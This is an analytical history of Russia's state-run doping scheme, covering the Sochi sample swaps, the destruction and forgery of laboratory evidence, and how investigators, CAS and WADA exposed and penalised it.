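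The second bottle was meant to settle this kind of dispute, but WADA had to decide to use it, and the athlete making the request had just failed a test.

The Russians concluded that they needed to open B bottles too. The FSB had been working on how to do this since 2011 and first succeeded in February 2013, with samples from two cyclists. Rodchenkov later said he had seen the tools, thin pieces of metal on handles that reminded him of a dentist's instruments. Officials then tried out the technique twice. In July 2013 they replaced a few samples at the World University Games in Kazan. After the World Athletics Championships in August, they did the same for four or five athletes before sending the samples to Lausanne.

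### Why Sochi needed a different method

The routine method depended on controlling everyone who saw the result of a screening test. At the Sochi Olympics in February 2014, foreign scientists worked in the laboratory alongside the Russians, and WADA sent independent observers. Nagornykh could not order a visiting analyst to ignore a positive, so the Russians had to replace the urine before anyone tested it. The laboratory could then analyze the samples correctly, and a foreigner who checked the work would find nothing wrong.

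The preparations took months. Velikodniy kept a list of 37 athletes whose samples the team would replace automatically. From late 2013 the training centre collected clean urine from protected athletes, up to four or five samples each, at times when the athletes expected no drugs to show. The Moscow laboratory checked that the samples were clean. The FSB then took them to Sochi and stored them in freezers in its own building beside the Olympic laboratory. Rodchenkov asked to inspect the store before the Games and found shopping bags labelled with the athletes' surnames.

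McLaren's two reports give the following sequence, most of it from Rodchenkov:

1. After giving a sample, a protected athlete photographed the doping control form, with its sample number, and sent the picture to the training centre. Rodionova or Velikodniy passed the number to Rodchenkov.
2. Blokhin fetched that athlete's clean urine from the FSB building and left it to thaw in a room next to the laboratory's secure area.
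3. A member of the laboratory staff slipped the athlete's sealed B bottle into his coat pocket in the storage room. Around midnight, when the foreign staff had left, he passed the A and B bottles through a small hole in the wall to the team next door.
4. Blokhin took the B bottle away and brought it back open, up to two hours later.
5. The team threw away the original urine and filled both bottles with the clean urine, which they had adjusted with salt or water.
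6. They closed the bottles and passed them back through the hole. The day shift analysed them in the morning and found no drugs.

The team had to make this adjustment because the officer who collects a sample writes its specific gravity on the form. If the laboratory had found noticeably denser or thinner urine, someone might have asked why. The team added salt to raise the reading or distilled water to lower it. In several cases it added so much salt that the urine could not have come from a healthy person, which later helped to prove the fraud.

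The FSB also took steps to avoid discovery. Blokhin had a pass to the laboratory as a sewage and plumbing worker for a maintenance company. Rodchenkov says the FSB followed a WADA observer so that it could warn the team if he came to the laboratory at night. The FSB had its own office on the fourth floor, near Rodchenkov's.

No Russian tested positive in Sochi. The plan was weakest for athletes officials added during or just before the Games, including members of the women's ice hockey team. Rodchenkov worried that there was too little clean urine from them, or none. Investigators later found male DNA in samples from two of the hockey players.

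### New rules, and the emergency of December 2014

After Sochi, the Moscow laboratory went on replacing samples about once a month, although a new rule had made this harder. From 1 January 2014, WADA required laboratories to enter the steroid profile of every urine sample in its ADAMS database for the biological passport, and these profiles could reveal that the urine came from another person. Officials responded partly by leaving data out. McLaren describes eight weightlifters who had abnormal profiles at the 2014 national championships. The laboratory sent their figures to Velikodniy, but the entries in ADAMS are blank.

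In early December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about doping in Russian athletics. On 7 December WADA wrote to tell Rodchenkov that it was coming to collect the samples in his laboratory and that he should keep them safe. Its staff arrived ten days later.

The laboratory used those ten days to destroy evidence. It had falsified many results that summer and still held the samples that could prove it. Rodchenkov first destroyed the samples from before 10 September. A laboratory could normally have thrown these away because they had passed the minimum storage period of 90 days, but WADA had just asked for the samples to be saved. It isn't clear how many he destroyed. McLaren gives about 8,000 in one passage and 1,417 in another. The larger figure seems closer, because McLaren also writes that the laboratory held about 10,000 samples when WADA's letter arrived, and WADA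 took away only about 3,500.

The laboratory still had to hand over the samples from the previous three months. Rodchenkov listed 37 that he thought another laboratory might find positive (this is a different list from the Sochi one, which also had 37 entries). On the evening of 12 December he took the problem to Nagornykh, and they decided they could explain some of the results. Rodchenkov recalls Nagornykh saying he would call in the "magicians", meaning the FSB, to deal with the rest. FSB officers came that night, and in the morning the staff found the bottles without their caps.

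For Sochi, the Russians had spent months collecting clean urine from the athletes themselves, but now they had only a few days and no clean urine from many of the athletes. They used other people's urine, choosing samples with a similar steroid profile and sometimes mixing urine from two people to get a closer match. They then adjusted the urine and closed the bottles. WADA's staff took the samples to Lausanne, where they remained available for DNA tests.

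The destruction removed most of the evidence from before September, and an unannounced inspection might have saved it. But WADA's visit forced the Russians into hurried work that investigators could later detect. The FSB disbanded its bottle-opening team in July 2015, and WADA suspended the laboratory that November.

### What Russia denies and what it has conceded

The Russian government has never accepted that the state ran a doping programme. In March 2017 President Putin said that Russia's anti-doping system had failed and that Russia itself was to blame, but he denied that the state had ever supported doping. The official view is that Rodchenkov and some other individuals were responsible.

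Officials have at times conceded more than that. After McLaren's first report, the government suspended Nagornykh, Zhelanova and Rodionova, and by December 2016 it had dismissed all three. McLaren considers this an implicit confirmation of his findings, but it is weak evidence, because a government would also dismiss officials who had acted without its permission. Mutko, meanwhile, became a deputy prime minister. In December 2016 RUSADA's acting head, Anna Antseliovich, described the scheme to the *New York Times* as an institutional conspiracy but said top officials were not involved. RUSADA then complained that the newspaper had taken her words out of context. In September 2018 the new sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, wrote to WADA that Russia accepted an IOC decision based on a finding that ministry officials had taken part.

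Some evidence supports the claim that Rodchenkov acted for his own profit. McLaren mentions an email from Pishchalnikova suggesting that athletes had to pay a coach and Rodchenkov to make positive tests disappear. Rodchenkov may have both hidden results on a minister's orders and taken money for it. But bribery alone doesn't explain why an official of the training centre sent the laboratory lists of athletes whose positive tests it should hide, or why an FSB officer had a plumber's pass to the Olympic laboratory.

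Russian sports bodies have also had chances to challenge the evidence. In August 2016 the Russian Paralympic Committee appealed to CAS against its ban from the Rio Games and called McLaren's evidence "not proven" and "one-sided", but it chose not to cross-examine him and offered no evidence to rebut his. The more serious dispute is therefore about how far above Nagornykh knowledge of the scheme went. McLaren's own description changed slightly, from a "State-dictated" system in his July report to an "institutional conspiracy" in December.

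### Which safeguards failed, and why

One employee could make a false entry in ADAMS in a few moments. The sealed bottle and the foreign staff in Sochi were much harder to get past, because the ministry controlled neither. The Russians needed a security-service project lasting more than a year, a store of frozen urine and a hole in a wall, and they left physical traces that a false database entry would not have.

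| Safeguard | What it assumed | How the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who arrive unannounced and watch the athlete | The officer has no reason to help the athlete | Bribed officers warned athletes or accepted clean urine |
| Samples coded by number | The agency keeps the names from the laboratory | RUSADA gave the names to the ministry; in Sochi the athletes sent in their own sample numbers |
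| An accredited laboratory | A laboratory that can find drugs will report them | The laboratory found the drugs and asked the ministry what to report |
| Independence of the laboratory | Its director can refuse the government | The minister had kept the director in his post, and the FSB had enlisted him |
| Results entered in ADAMS | The laboratory enters what it found | It entered negatives for the athletes whom the ministry chose to save |
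| The laboratory's own records (LIMS) | Changes leave a trace that outsiders can see | Staff changed the records in a version that outsiders couldn't audit |
| The sealed B bottle | Nobody can open it without visible damage | The FSB learned to open and close it, leaving marks that only a microscope showed |
| Steroid profiles | The laboratory enters every profile, and replaced urine will not match | The laboratory left profiles blank or looked for urine with similar values |
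| Foreign staff and observers in Sochi | They are present whenever someone could tamper with a sample | The team worked at night and kept watch on an observer |
| Storage for later analysis | The laboratory will preserve evidence against itself | It destroyed old samples and replaced the urine in newer ones |
| Inspection by WADA | The laboratory can't prepare for it | WADA gave ten days' notice in December 2014 |

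## How the Russian scheme was exposed and proved (2010 to 2018)

### Why routine supervision missed it

WADA supervised Russia largely through records that Russian officials had written, and some of those records looked good. Pound, McLaren and Younger (2015) describe bribed testers and leaked test dates in Russian athletics in *The Independent Commission Report #1*, but they also found that RUSADA compared well with other national agencies in ordering special analyses, such as those for EPO. RUSADA could safely order thorough tests because the laboratory would hide the results.

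An auditor could have seen that RUSADA entered some doping control forms in ADAMS late or not at all, tested too little for growth hormone, and accepted whereabouts filings that were wrong or missing. But an honest, badly run agency might have the same faults. To tell the difference, WADA needed a witness from inside the system or samples it could analyse elsewhere.

WADA had chances to get both testimony and physical evidence. The discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova wrote to the agency in December 2012 that the Moscow laboratory had swapped urine, and the bottles that could have been used to test her claim were then in Lausanne. McLaren also cites a *Mail on Sunday* investigation of July 2013, which alleged that Russian coaches were ordering athletes to dope and that the Moscow laboratory was covering it up.

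In November 2013 a WADA disciplinary panel met in Johannesburg because of doubts about the reliability of the laboratory's results. It recommended suspending the laboratory for six months unless it improved its quality controls. The laboratory kept its accreditation and ran the testing in Sochi three months later. The panel had treated the wrong results as a problem of competence that better procedures could fix, but staff were producing some of them deliberately.

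### Stepanov's warnings and WADA's powers

Vitaly Stepanov worked for RUSADA from 2008 to 2011. At the Vancouver Winter Olympics in February 2010, he told WADA staff that his agency was helping athletes to dope. By his own account, he sent WADA about 200 emails and 50 letters over the next three years. His wife Yuliya was an 800-metre runner whose coaches had supplied her with drugs. After she was banned in 2013 over her biological passport, she began secretly recording coaches, officials and other athletes.

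WADA's management later said that it had lacked the power to investigate. The Code did not expressly let WADA run its own inquiries into doping until a new version took effect on 1 January 2015. Before then, WADA normally passed allegations to the organisation responsible for the athlete. In this case that meant RUSADA, the Russian athletics federation or the international athletics federation, and people in all three were involved in the wrongdoing. Forwarding the Stepanovs' evidence could also have put the couple in danger.

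This explains part of the delay, but WADA could have done more before 2015. In 2012 it had ordered the tests that produced the 67 samples and moved the bottles to Switzerland, and no rule stopped it from having the remaining B bottles opened. Pishchalnikova's case is worse. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that WADA had forwarded her email to Russian sports officials. The Russian federation banned her for ten years.

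WADA believed it could not investigate the Stepanovs' claims. In early 2014 its chief investigator, Jack Robertson, a former United States drug-enforcement agent, therefore put them in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a reporter for the German broadcaster ARD, who could publish the claims.

### The documentary and the Pound commission

ARD broadcast Seppelt's film on 3 December 2014, with the Stepanovs' recordings as its main evidence. Within two weeks WADA had appointed a commission of three: Richard Pound, WADA's first president; Richard McLaren, who later led the Sochi inquiry; and Günter Younger, a cybercrime specialist from the Bavarian police. WADA's annual report for 2015 dates the formal start of their work to 1 January 2015, the day WADA's new investigative powers began. According to WADA, the inquiry cost 1.5 million dollars.

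The commission checked the recordings against interviews, documents, passport data and visits to training camps. It found that coaches supplied drugs and that athletes who refused could lose their place on the national team. Doping continued while Russia was under investigation. In June 2015, testers collected samples at a training camp in Saransk, and nine tested positive for EPO.

One athlete had said in the film that 99% of the national team doped, but Pound and colleagues found too little evidence for that figure. They sent cases against five athletes, four coaches and one doctor to the international federation, though they believed far more people were involved.

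The commission also interviewed Rodchenkov about the samples he had destroyed in December 2014. He first claimed to have misunderstood WADA's instructions, but the commission did not believe him. He later admitted destroying 1,417 samples to limit what WADA could find.

In November 2015 the commission published its conclusions, including that the laboratory had covered up positive tests and that the Russian state had interfered in its work. But it saw Rodchenkov mainly as a corrupt official who took money from athletes. It did not find the deputy minister's orders to save or quarantine individual athletes, although he was still issuing them during its inquiry. Its terms of reference also limited it largely to athletics, so it had little reason to look at weightlifters or skiers.

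Other countries' agencies also saw the findings as a failure of supervision. Paul Melia, the head of Canada's anti-doping body, argued in CCES's *Canadian anti-doping efforts undermined by inconsistent enforcement of the standards* (2015) that Canada's efforts are worth little unless WADA oversees other countries much more strictly.

### The federation that delayed its own cases

A suspicious biological passport leads to a ban only if a federation brings the case. In athletics, the experts flagged Russian athletes, but people close to the federation's president obstructed the cases.

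Lamine Diack of Senegal had led the international athletics federation since 1999. In November 2011 he assigned his legal adviser, Habib Cissé, to manage the passport cases of Russian athletes, according to *The Independent Commission Report #2* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2016). The commission found no such arrangement for any other country. Cissé asked the anti-doping department for its list of pending Russian cases, and the staff thought the request normal because Diack had approved his role.

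French newspapers later reported that Diack had told investigators that Cissé was to take the lists to Valentin Balakhnichev and discuss an arrangement. Balakhnichev was both president of the Russian athletics federation and treasurer of the international one, which gave him a conflict of interest in every Russian case.

Some athletes paid to have their cases delayed. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova had abnormal passport values but still ran at the 2012 London Olympics after paying about 450,000 euros. When she was banned anyway, a company called Black Tidings refunded her 300,000 euros. The refund left a bank record linking people around the federation to the scheme.

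Even officials outside Diack's inner circle worried about publicity. In July 2013, shortly before the World Championships in Moscow, the federation's deputy general secretary, Nick Davies, suggested in an email that if the Russian athletes with unannounced cases stayed off the team, the federation might as well wait until after the event to announce those cases.

The commission gave its evidence to Interpol, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The prosecutors could seize documents and arrest people, which neither WADA nor the commission could do. A Paris court convicted Diack of corruption in 2020.

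### Rodchenkov becomes a witness

Rodchenkov lost his post after the first Pound report and left for the United States with help from the film-maker Bryan Fogel. In May 2016 he told the *New York Times* how he and the FSB had swapped urine samples in Sochi. WADA appointed McLaren a week later and gave him 57 days to report, so that sports bodies could act on his findings before the Rio Olympics in August. He had to leave the work on individual athletes for a second report in December.

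Rodchenkov was hard to rely on as a witness because he had falsified results for years and had misled the Pound commission, on which McLaren had served. McLaren still concluded that he was truthful this time, partly because the United States might deport him if he lied to the inquiry. That reason is weak, because a man who needs protection also has an incentive to make his story more valuable. McLaren's stronger reason was that physical evidence supported the account. Other witnesses also confirmed parts of it in confidence, but many were afraid to talk, which made the physical evidence more important.

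### Testing the account against the bottles

No witness had seen anyone remove a cap from a sealed B bottle, so McLaren had to find out whether it was possible. He hired an expert in tool marks from a forensic organisation based in Britain and gave him new bottles of the type used in Sochi. The expert thought that the FSB had probably pushed thin, flexible strips of metal between the cap and the bottle to lift the ring that locks the cap. He removed and replaced caps himself, once in front of McLaren, without leaving damage that an untrained person would notice. But he could see scratches inside the cap under a microscope.

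He then looked for similar scratches on bottles from athletes whom the Russians had protected in Sochi, and found them on every Olympic bottle he examined. McLaren gives the number of these bottles as 44 in his summary and 96 in his chapter on Sochi. Of 21 bottles from the Paralympics, 18 had marks, and leaked urine hid the insides of the other three caps.

The samples that WADA removed from Moscow after its December 2014 visit helped show whether the scratches came from tampering or from ordinary handling. McLaren had 26 of the 37 samples that Rodchenkov had listed as a problem at the time. The expert found marks on 25 of the bottles and none on the other. Rodchenkov had said that nobody had opened that bottle, because its result was only arguably positive, but the expert did not know this. If he had picked one bottle at random, he would have had a one in 26 chance of picking the right one.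 The test would have been even stronger with more unopened bottles mixed in without his knowledge.

### Salt and DNA

The London laboratory measured the salt in 96 samples from Sochi to check Rodchenkov's account of how his team adjusted the density of clean urine. A kidney specialist then compared the results with what a healthy body can produce. Six samples contained too much salt and two contained too little. The B bottles for all eight had scratches. Three of the samples from December 2014 also had impossibly little salt.

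The other 88 results from Sochi don't rule out tampering, because the salt test detects only large adjustments, and urine that already had roughly the right density would have needed none.

DNA testing has a different limitation. The Sochi team usually had the athlete's own clean urine, so the DNA would still match after a successful swap. McLaren found matching DNA for the athletes on the main protected list, but this is consistent with both his account and the innocent explanation.

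McLaren looked for mismatches among 12 athletes whom officials had added to the list late and for whom Rodchenkov had worried about a shortage of clean urine. He found male DNA in urine from two of them, both women's ice hockey players. One had given two samples, and both contained male DNA and impossibly high levels of salt. McLaren calls the evidence of tampering "incontrovertible" for both players. It is very strong for the player with the high salt levels. For the other, it rests on the DNA and the scratches, so contamination is a little harder to exclude.

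For the samples from December 2014, his team searched laboratories around the world for earlier urine from the same athletes. It found mismatches or other irregularities in eight of the 26 samples according to one chapter of the report, and in ten according to another. In one case the physical evidence matched a written plan. A spreadsheet from 13 December 2014 proposed filling a wrestler's bottle with urine from two other samples, and the laboratory found DNA from two women in the bottle, one of them the wrestler herself.

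### Comparing the files with WADA's database

McLaren's investigators also examined Rodchenkov's hard drives and laptop backups, restored deleted files, and reviewed more than 4,000 spreadsheets. They checked the metadata, which records when a file was created or changed, and concluded that the documents dated from the time of the events.

They then compared the files with ADAMS, the database WADA keeps outside Russia. By December 2016 they had found more than 1,000 positive screening results and over 800 instructions from the ministry. ADAMS listed more than 500 of the positive screens as negative.

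Such a contradiction alone does not show which record is false, since someone could have forged the spreadsheets. Later analysis of real samples helped to settle this. Before McLaren asked for any retests, the IOC had reanalysed the London 2012 samples of 16 athletes on the laboratory's pre-departure list. Four tested positive for turinabol, the drug the list showed for them. A fifth, whose result was missing from the list, also tested positive for it. Rodchenkov's files had therefore predicted results that another laboratory obtained independently.

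McLaren's scientific adviser, Christiane Ayotte, found another contradiction without using those files. She asked the new director of the Moscow laboratory for data on a well-known female track and field athlete. In ADAMS, the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone in her sample was 1.3, which is normal, but in the laboratory's own records it was above 6.

Together these tests make it very unlikely that Rodchenkov made up the scheme, but they cannot show who in the government approved it.

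### Counting athletes

McLaren wrote that "over 1000 Russian athletes" were "involved in or benefiting from" the concealment. News reports often treated this as the number of proven dopers, but his figures measure several different things:

| Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Russian athletes who appeared to have taken part in the concealment or gained from it |
| 695 | Russian athletes whom he could identify and whose evidence he sent to WADA for the federations |
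| 246 | Athletes who may have taken part knowingly, for instance by supplying clean urine |
| 1 | A weightlifter whose hidden positive a laboratory could still confirm, because both bottles survived |

He did not assess whether the evidence was enough to convict any of them. An official could hide an athlete's positive result without telling the athlete. A few positive screens might also have had an innocent explanation, such as a medical exemption, a dose below the reporting limit, or a drug banned only during competition.

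The federations had to turn this intelligence into cases, and they struggled. In September 2017 the *New York Times* reported that WADA had agreed to the dismissal of 95 of the first 96 cases reviewed, because the evidence was insufficient. The Moscow laboratory had destroyed many of the samples. It still held more than 300 others that McLaren wanted to examine, but Russian investigators had sealed the storage area.

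The Code's rule that athletes are responsible for whatever is in their samples also helped little, because it applies only when a sample contains the drug. Once officials had replaced an athlete's urine, a prosecutor had to prove that the athlete had used a drug or helped with the swap.

### The IOC's two commissions

The IOC dealt with the system and the athletes separately. Samuel Schmid, a former president of Switzerland, led the commission that examined the role of Russian institutions. In December 2017 the commission confirmed systematic manipulation in Moscow and Sochi, but reported finding no documented, independent evidence that the highest state authorities had known of the scheme or supported it.

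Denis Oswald, a Swiss IOC member, led the commission on individual athletes in Sochi. It had forensic scientists in Lausanne re-examine the bottles, and it heard the athletes' defences. By January 2018 it had sanctioned 43 Russians, taking away their results from Sochi and banning them from all future Olympics.

A swap depended on the athlete's help, so if an athlete was on the protected list and there were signs of a swap, Oswald's commission inferred that the athlete had cooperated.

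### The CAS rulings of February 2018

CAS heard appeals from 39 of the 43 athletes in January 2018. On 1 February, eight days before the Winter Games opened in Pyeongchang, it annulled the sanctions on 28 of them. It upheld the violations for the other 11 but reduced their lifetime Olympic bans to exclusion from the 2018 Games.

The panels said their task was to decide whether the evidence against each athlete was sufficient, not whether Russia had run a scheme. The standard in doping cases is "comfortable satisfaction", which is stricter than a balance of probabilities but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panels found that the evidence against the 28 athletes did not meet that standard. CAS added that this did not mean they had been declared innocent.

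For the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov, an Olympic champion in Sochi, the panel looked for evidence of something he himself had done, such as taking the steroid mixture, giving clean urine or sending in his sample number. The protected list showed only what officials had planned for him. Rodchenkov testified by video link that he had never seen an athlete take the mixture or hand over clean urine.

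The evidence was stronger against the bobsledder Alexander Zubkov, who had carried the Russian flag at the opening ceremony in Sochi and won two gold medals. His samples contained his own DNA but an abnormal amount of salt, which suggested that someone had replaced his urine with clean urine he had supplied earlier. His violation stood, as did those of several women's ice hockey players.

The IOC replied that the panels had demanded more proof than earlier CAS decisions had and had given too little weight to the proven existence of the scheme. The critics had a serious point about incentives, because if a court requires direct evidence of each athlete's acts, a state that destroys samples and intimidates witnesses protects its athletes even after its scheme is exposed.

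But a genuine list is not enough to convict everyone on it. Suppose officials list 40 athletes, of whom 35 take the drugs and five refuse. Each athlete on the list is about 88% likely to have doped, but a court that banned all 40 would punish five clean athletes. The panels were probably right not to rely on the list alone. Oswald's inference was much stronger where a bottle had clearly been opened and contained the athlete's own clean urine, because somebody must have collected that urine beforehand, though the athlete might not have known why officials wanted it.

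### What happened to the whistleblowers

The Stepanovs left Russia before the documentary appeared and later moved to the United States. President Putin's spokesman compared Yuliya Stepanova to Judas. The international athletics federation cleared her to compete as a neutral athlete in 2016, but the IOC refused to let her run in Rio, partly because she had served a doping ban. That August, hackers broke into her account in ADAMS, the database that held the address she had filed so testers could find her for unannounced tests. The breach put her in danger, and the family moved again.

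Rodchenkov has lived in hiding in the United States under official protection. Russia brought criminal charges against him and sought his arrest. Two former heads of RUSADA died within two weeks of each other in February 2016. Nobody has publicly proved foul play, but the deaths made possible witnesses more afraid.

Pound and colleagues observed in 2015 that many sports bodies treat informants more harshly than the dopers they report. WADA already had a hotline and could agree to shorter bans for athletes who gave substantial help. In 2017 it opened a secure reporting system called Speak Up, with a policy on confidentiality and support for informants. Since 2021 the Code has made it a doping violation to threaten or retaliate against someone for reporting. In 2020 the United States passed the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which makes it a crime to run doping schemes at major international competitions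 and extends legal protection to people who report them.

These rules can end the career of a coach who threatens an athlete, but they have no power over a security service. The main Russian witnesses spoke publicly only after they had left the country.

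## Penalties, repairs and Russia's disputed return (2015 to 2026)

On 18 November 2015, nine days after Pound's commission published its first report, WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code and suspended the Moscow laboratory. RUSADA regained compliant status in September 2018, lost it again in December 2020 and has not recovered it since. The second time, RUSADA was held responsible for a falsified copy of the laboratory's data that Russian authorities had given WADA. The decision had little to do with how RUSADA tested athletes.

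### Testing in Russia without RUSADA

In 2015 non-compliant status had few fixed consequences. WADA could stop RUSADA from testing, but it could not keep Russian teams out of the Olympics, so other sports bodies each decided for themselves. For the 2016 Rio Games, the IOC left most of the decisions to each sport's federation. Athletics excluded almost its whole Russian team, while several other sports admitted nearly everyone. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, more than 100 Russians missed the Games.

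From early 2016 the British national agency planned the tests of Russian athletes in place of RUSADA, and foreign or private officers collected many of the samples. RUSADA no longer chose whom to test, but the state still controlled who could travel where. In June 2016 WADA reported that some athletes had given addresses in closed military towns, which testers need a permit to enter, and that armed security officers had threatened testers with expulsion. In June 2017 WADA let RUSADA plan tests again under supervision.

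### The compliance standard of 2018

WADA got a proper scale of penalties on 1 April 2018, when the International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories took effect. It grades an organisation's duties by importance, with "critical" at the top. An organisation that fails a duty normally gets time to correct the failure. If it doesn't, a Compliance Review Committee of outside experts makes a recommendation, and WADA's executive committee decides whether to send a formal notice. The notice sets out the penalties and what the organisation must do to return.

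WADA cannot impose these penalties alone if the organisation objects. It then has to take the case to CAS and prove the failure on the balance of probabilities, and CAS decides on the penalties. They can include:

- loss of seats on the boards of other sports bodies
- supervision of the organisation's testing, or a takeover by another agency, at its own expense
- loss of the right to host championships
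- exclusion of the country's flag, officials or athletes from major events
- in aggravated cases, a fine of 10% of annual income or 100,000 dollars, whichever is lower.

For a first critical failure by a national agency, the normal penalty bars its representatives from boards for at least a year and its country's athletes from the next Olympics or world championships. Both bans last longer if the agency still hasn't met the conditions for reinstatement. Athletes may be able to compete as neutrals if they can show that the failure did not affect them.

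A national agency's "representatives" include members of its country's government. WADA has no authority over a Russian minister, but it can require every other organisation that has signed the Code to deny that minister a seat or an accreditation. The penalty therefore affects a state through the events it wants to attend and host.

The standard doesn't apply to earlier conduct. In a legal note, WADA (2021) says that before April 2018 it had no proper legal basis for such a case, so it could use the new penalties only for a new compliance failure, not for the scheme that McLaren had described.

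### Reinstatement in exchange for a promise

By May 2018 RUSADA had met all but two of WADA's conditions. Russia had not publicly accepted McLaren's findings, and it had not given WADA access to the Moscow laboratory's data and stored samples. The Investigative Committee, a police body directly under the president, had sealed the laboratory and said its contents were evidence in a criminal case.

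WADA then softened both conditions. It stopped insisting on acceptance of McLaren's reports and settled for a letter in which the sports minister accepted the IOC's decision, which rested on Schmid's more cautious findings. In June, WADA had also asked for the Investigative Committee's unconditional agreement to hand over the data. The minister replied on 13 September that Russia would give access after WADA reinstated RUSADA and the Investigative Committee consented. *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruling that later settled the case, notes that this was not an unconditional agreement.

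On 20 September 2018 WADA's executive committee nevertheless voted 9–2 to reinstate RUSADA. It required Russia to deliver authentic data by 31 December 2018 and to allow any retesting of samples to be finished by 30 June 2019. The Canadian skier Beckie Scott had already resigned from the Compliance Review Committee over its recommendation to accept the deal, and WADA's vice-president, Linda Helleland of Norway, voted against it.

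Supporters of the deal argued that the laboratory was still sealed after nearly three years of exclusion. Without the data, federations could do little with McLaren's evidence, and they had already dropped almost all of the first cases they reviewed. The deal also gave Russia a critical obligation with a deadline under the new standard, which WADA had lacked before. If Russia broke its promise, WADA could ask CAS for the full range of penalties.

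Opponents replied that WADA was giving Russia what it wanted before receiving anything in return. They also saw a double standard, since athletes who miss a deadline for reporting their whereabouts get no such flexibility. The deal also left the records with Russia for several more months, and the Russian state had a strong motive to alter them.

Russia missed the first deadline. A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data, because Russian officials objected that the team's equipment was not certified under Russian law. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019. WADA's executive committee decided that month not to penalise the delay. Travis Tygart, head of the US anti-doping agency, USADA, objected that nobody had yet checked whether the data were genuine. In April the Russian authorities sent 2,262 stored samples.

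### How investigators found the changes

WADA could check the database copied in Moscow because a whistleblower had given it an earlier extract in October 2017. The extract came from LIMS, the laboratory's own database, and covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained positive screening results that the laboratory had never reported. WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne compared the two versions and found that some of those results were missing from the Moscow copy.

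RUSADA argued that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy, and a difference between the two copies didn't show which one was false. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them, so the scientists could recover fragments of deleted files from the laboratory's own disks. These fragments agreed with the whistleblower's copy.

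They also reconstructed when somebody had made the changes:

| Date | What happened in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Somebody set the system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 database backups, overwrote empty disk space with zeros and erased the records of these commands |
| 1 to 9 January 2019 | Somebody deleted 19,982 files and folders |
| 8 January | Somebody replaced the database with an altered one while the clock showed May 2015 |
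| 16 January, during WADA's visit | Somebody set back the clock on a second server and wiped one of its disks |

Setting the clock back made new files look years old. On 8 January, the operator tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, which set the clock to 1 August 2019.

The laboratory's system administrator admitted to setting back clocks and deleting files but called it routine maintenance. The Russian experts said he had removed the 450 backups to free space, although the disk was about 93% empty. RUSADA told CAS on the eve of the hearing that he had severe pneumonia, so WADA's lawyers never questioned him.

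Some changes protected individual athletes. In one 2013 track and field sample, somebody had brought the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone down to normal. Somebody had also removed a skater's positive result for furosemide, a drug that can hide doping by diluting urine.

Other changes supported the Russian government's account of the scandal. The laboratory's staff had sent each other messages through LIMS. The investigators found that somebody had rewritten three of these, added ten and deleted 25. In the new versions, Rodchenkov and his colleague Timofey Sobolevsky appeared to be making clean samples look positive to extort money from athletes. The deleted messages included one in which Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who handled samples, mentioned about 15 pre-departure samples in a refrigerator. Kudryavtsev had testified for the Russian side against Rodchenkov in earlier CAS cases.

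One message, from 2 July 2013, exists in three places:

| Where the investigators found it | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The whistleblower's copy | Sobolevsky | Kudryavtsev says they will soon hand something over |
| A deleted log recovered from the laboratory's disk | Sobolevsky | The same words |
| The database that WADA received | Rodchenkov | Sobolevsky suggests telling Kudryavtsev about their scheme to take money from athletes |

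The forgery also left technical traces. The rewritten messages had serial numbers that did not fit their dates. Where the new text was too long for the original space, the system had stored it in two pieces, which it had done with no other message. At the hearing, RUSADA's expert could not explain why text from the whistleblower's copy was among the deleted data on the laboratory's disk, unless that text was genuine.

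The Russian experts had pointed WADA to these messages in August 2019, apparently expecting them to discredit Rodchenkov. In October the sports ministry supplied more data to support its explanation. WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered this data too, only days before delivery.

This also shows that the minister's letter of September 2018 gave little assurance. CAS read it as confirming that the government no longer disputed the doping scheme, but within four months somebody had planted messages in a laboratory under police control to blame the scheme on Rodchenkov.

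### Four years, reduced to two

On 9 December 2019 WADA's executive committee unanimously proposed penalties lasting four years. RUSADA disputed them, and a CAS panel of three arbitrators heard the case in November 2020. On 17 December it found RUSADA non-compliant, but it gave WADA only part of what it had asked for:

| | WADA's request | CAS's order |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Two years |
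| Events | Olympics, Paralympics, world championships, Youth Olympics and other multi-sport events | Olympics, Paralympics and world championships |
| Athletes | Neutrals only, and only if they could show they were not implicated | Neutrals, unless already banned for another reason |
| Uniform | No reference to Russia | National colours allowed, and the name "Russia" if "neutral athlete" was equally prominent |
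| Flag and anthem | Barred | Barred, though spectators could bring flags |
| Government officials | Barred from boards and events | Barred, with exceptions such as guests of the host country's leader |
| Hosting | None for four years, and no bid for the 2032 Games | No hosting or bidding for two years |
| Fine | 10% of RUSADA's 2019 income or 100,000 dollars, whichever was lower | The same |

The panel had no doubt about the facts, and wrote that the conduct "could hardly be more serious" and that senior levels of the Russian government were involved. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of changing anything, and RUSADA argued that it could not be liable for a laboratory that the police had sealed. The panel rejected this defence because accepting it would let a government wreck its country's testing and escape all penalties by keeping the national agency out of the plot.

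Holding the national agency responsible for the state's actions is hard on an honest agency, but it is better than holding nobody responsible, which would be the result otherwise because WADA has no contract with the Investigative Committee.

The panel halved the four-year period on grounds of proportionality. It pointed out that standard penalties for a first critical failure are shorter and that WADA had meant the period to cover only one summer and one winter Games. It also did not want to punish a new generation of athletes more than necessary. WADA complained that the panel had not fully explained these reductions.

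The shorter period mattered less than the headlines suggested, because two years from December 2020 still covered both the Tokyo Games, which the pandemic had delayed to 2021, and the Beijing Winter Games of February 2022. The Russians competed at both under the initials of their Olympic committee, in national colours.

The change to the athletes' conditions had a larger effect. WADA wanted to admit only athletes with no incriminating evidence in LIMS or McLaren's files, no altered data and a minimum number of recent tests. The panel thought this would leave athletes searching through 23 terabytes of data and lead to endless litigation. It added that WADA had held the whistleblower's copy since 2017 and could have passed evidence to the federations.

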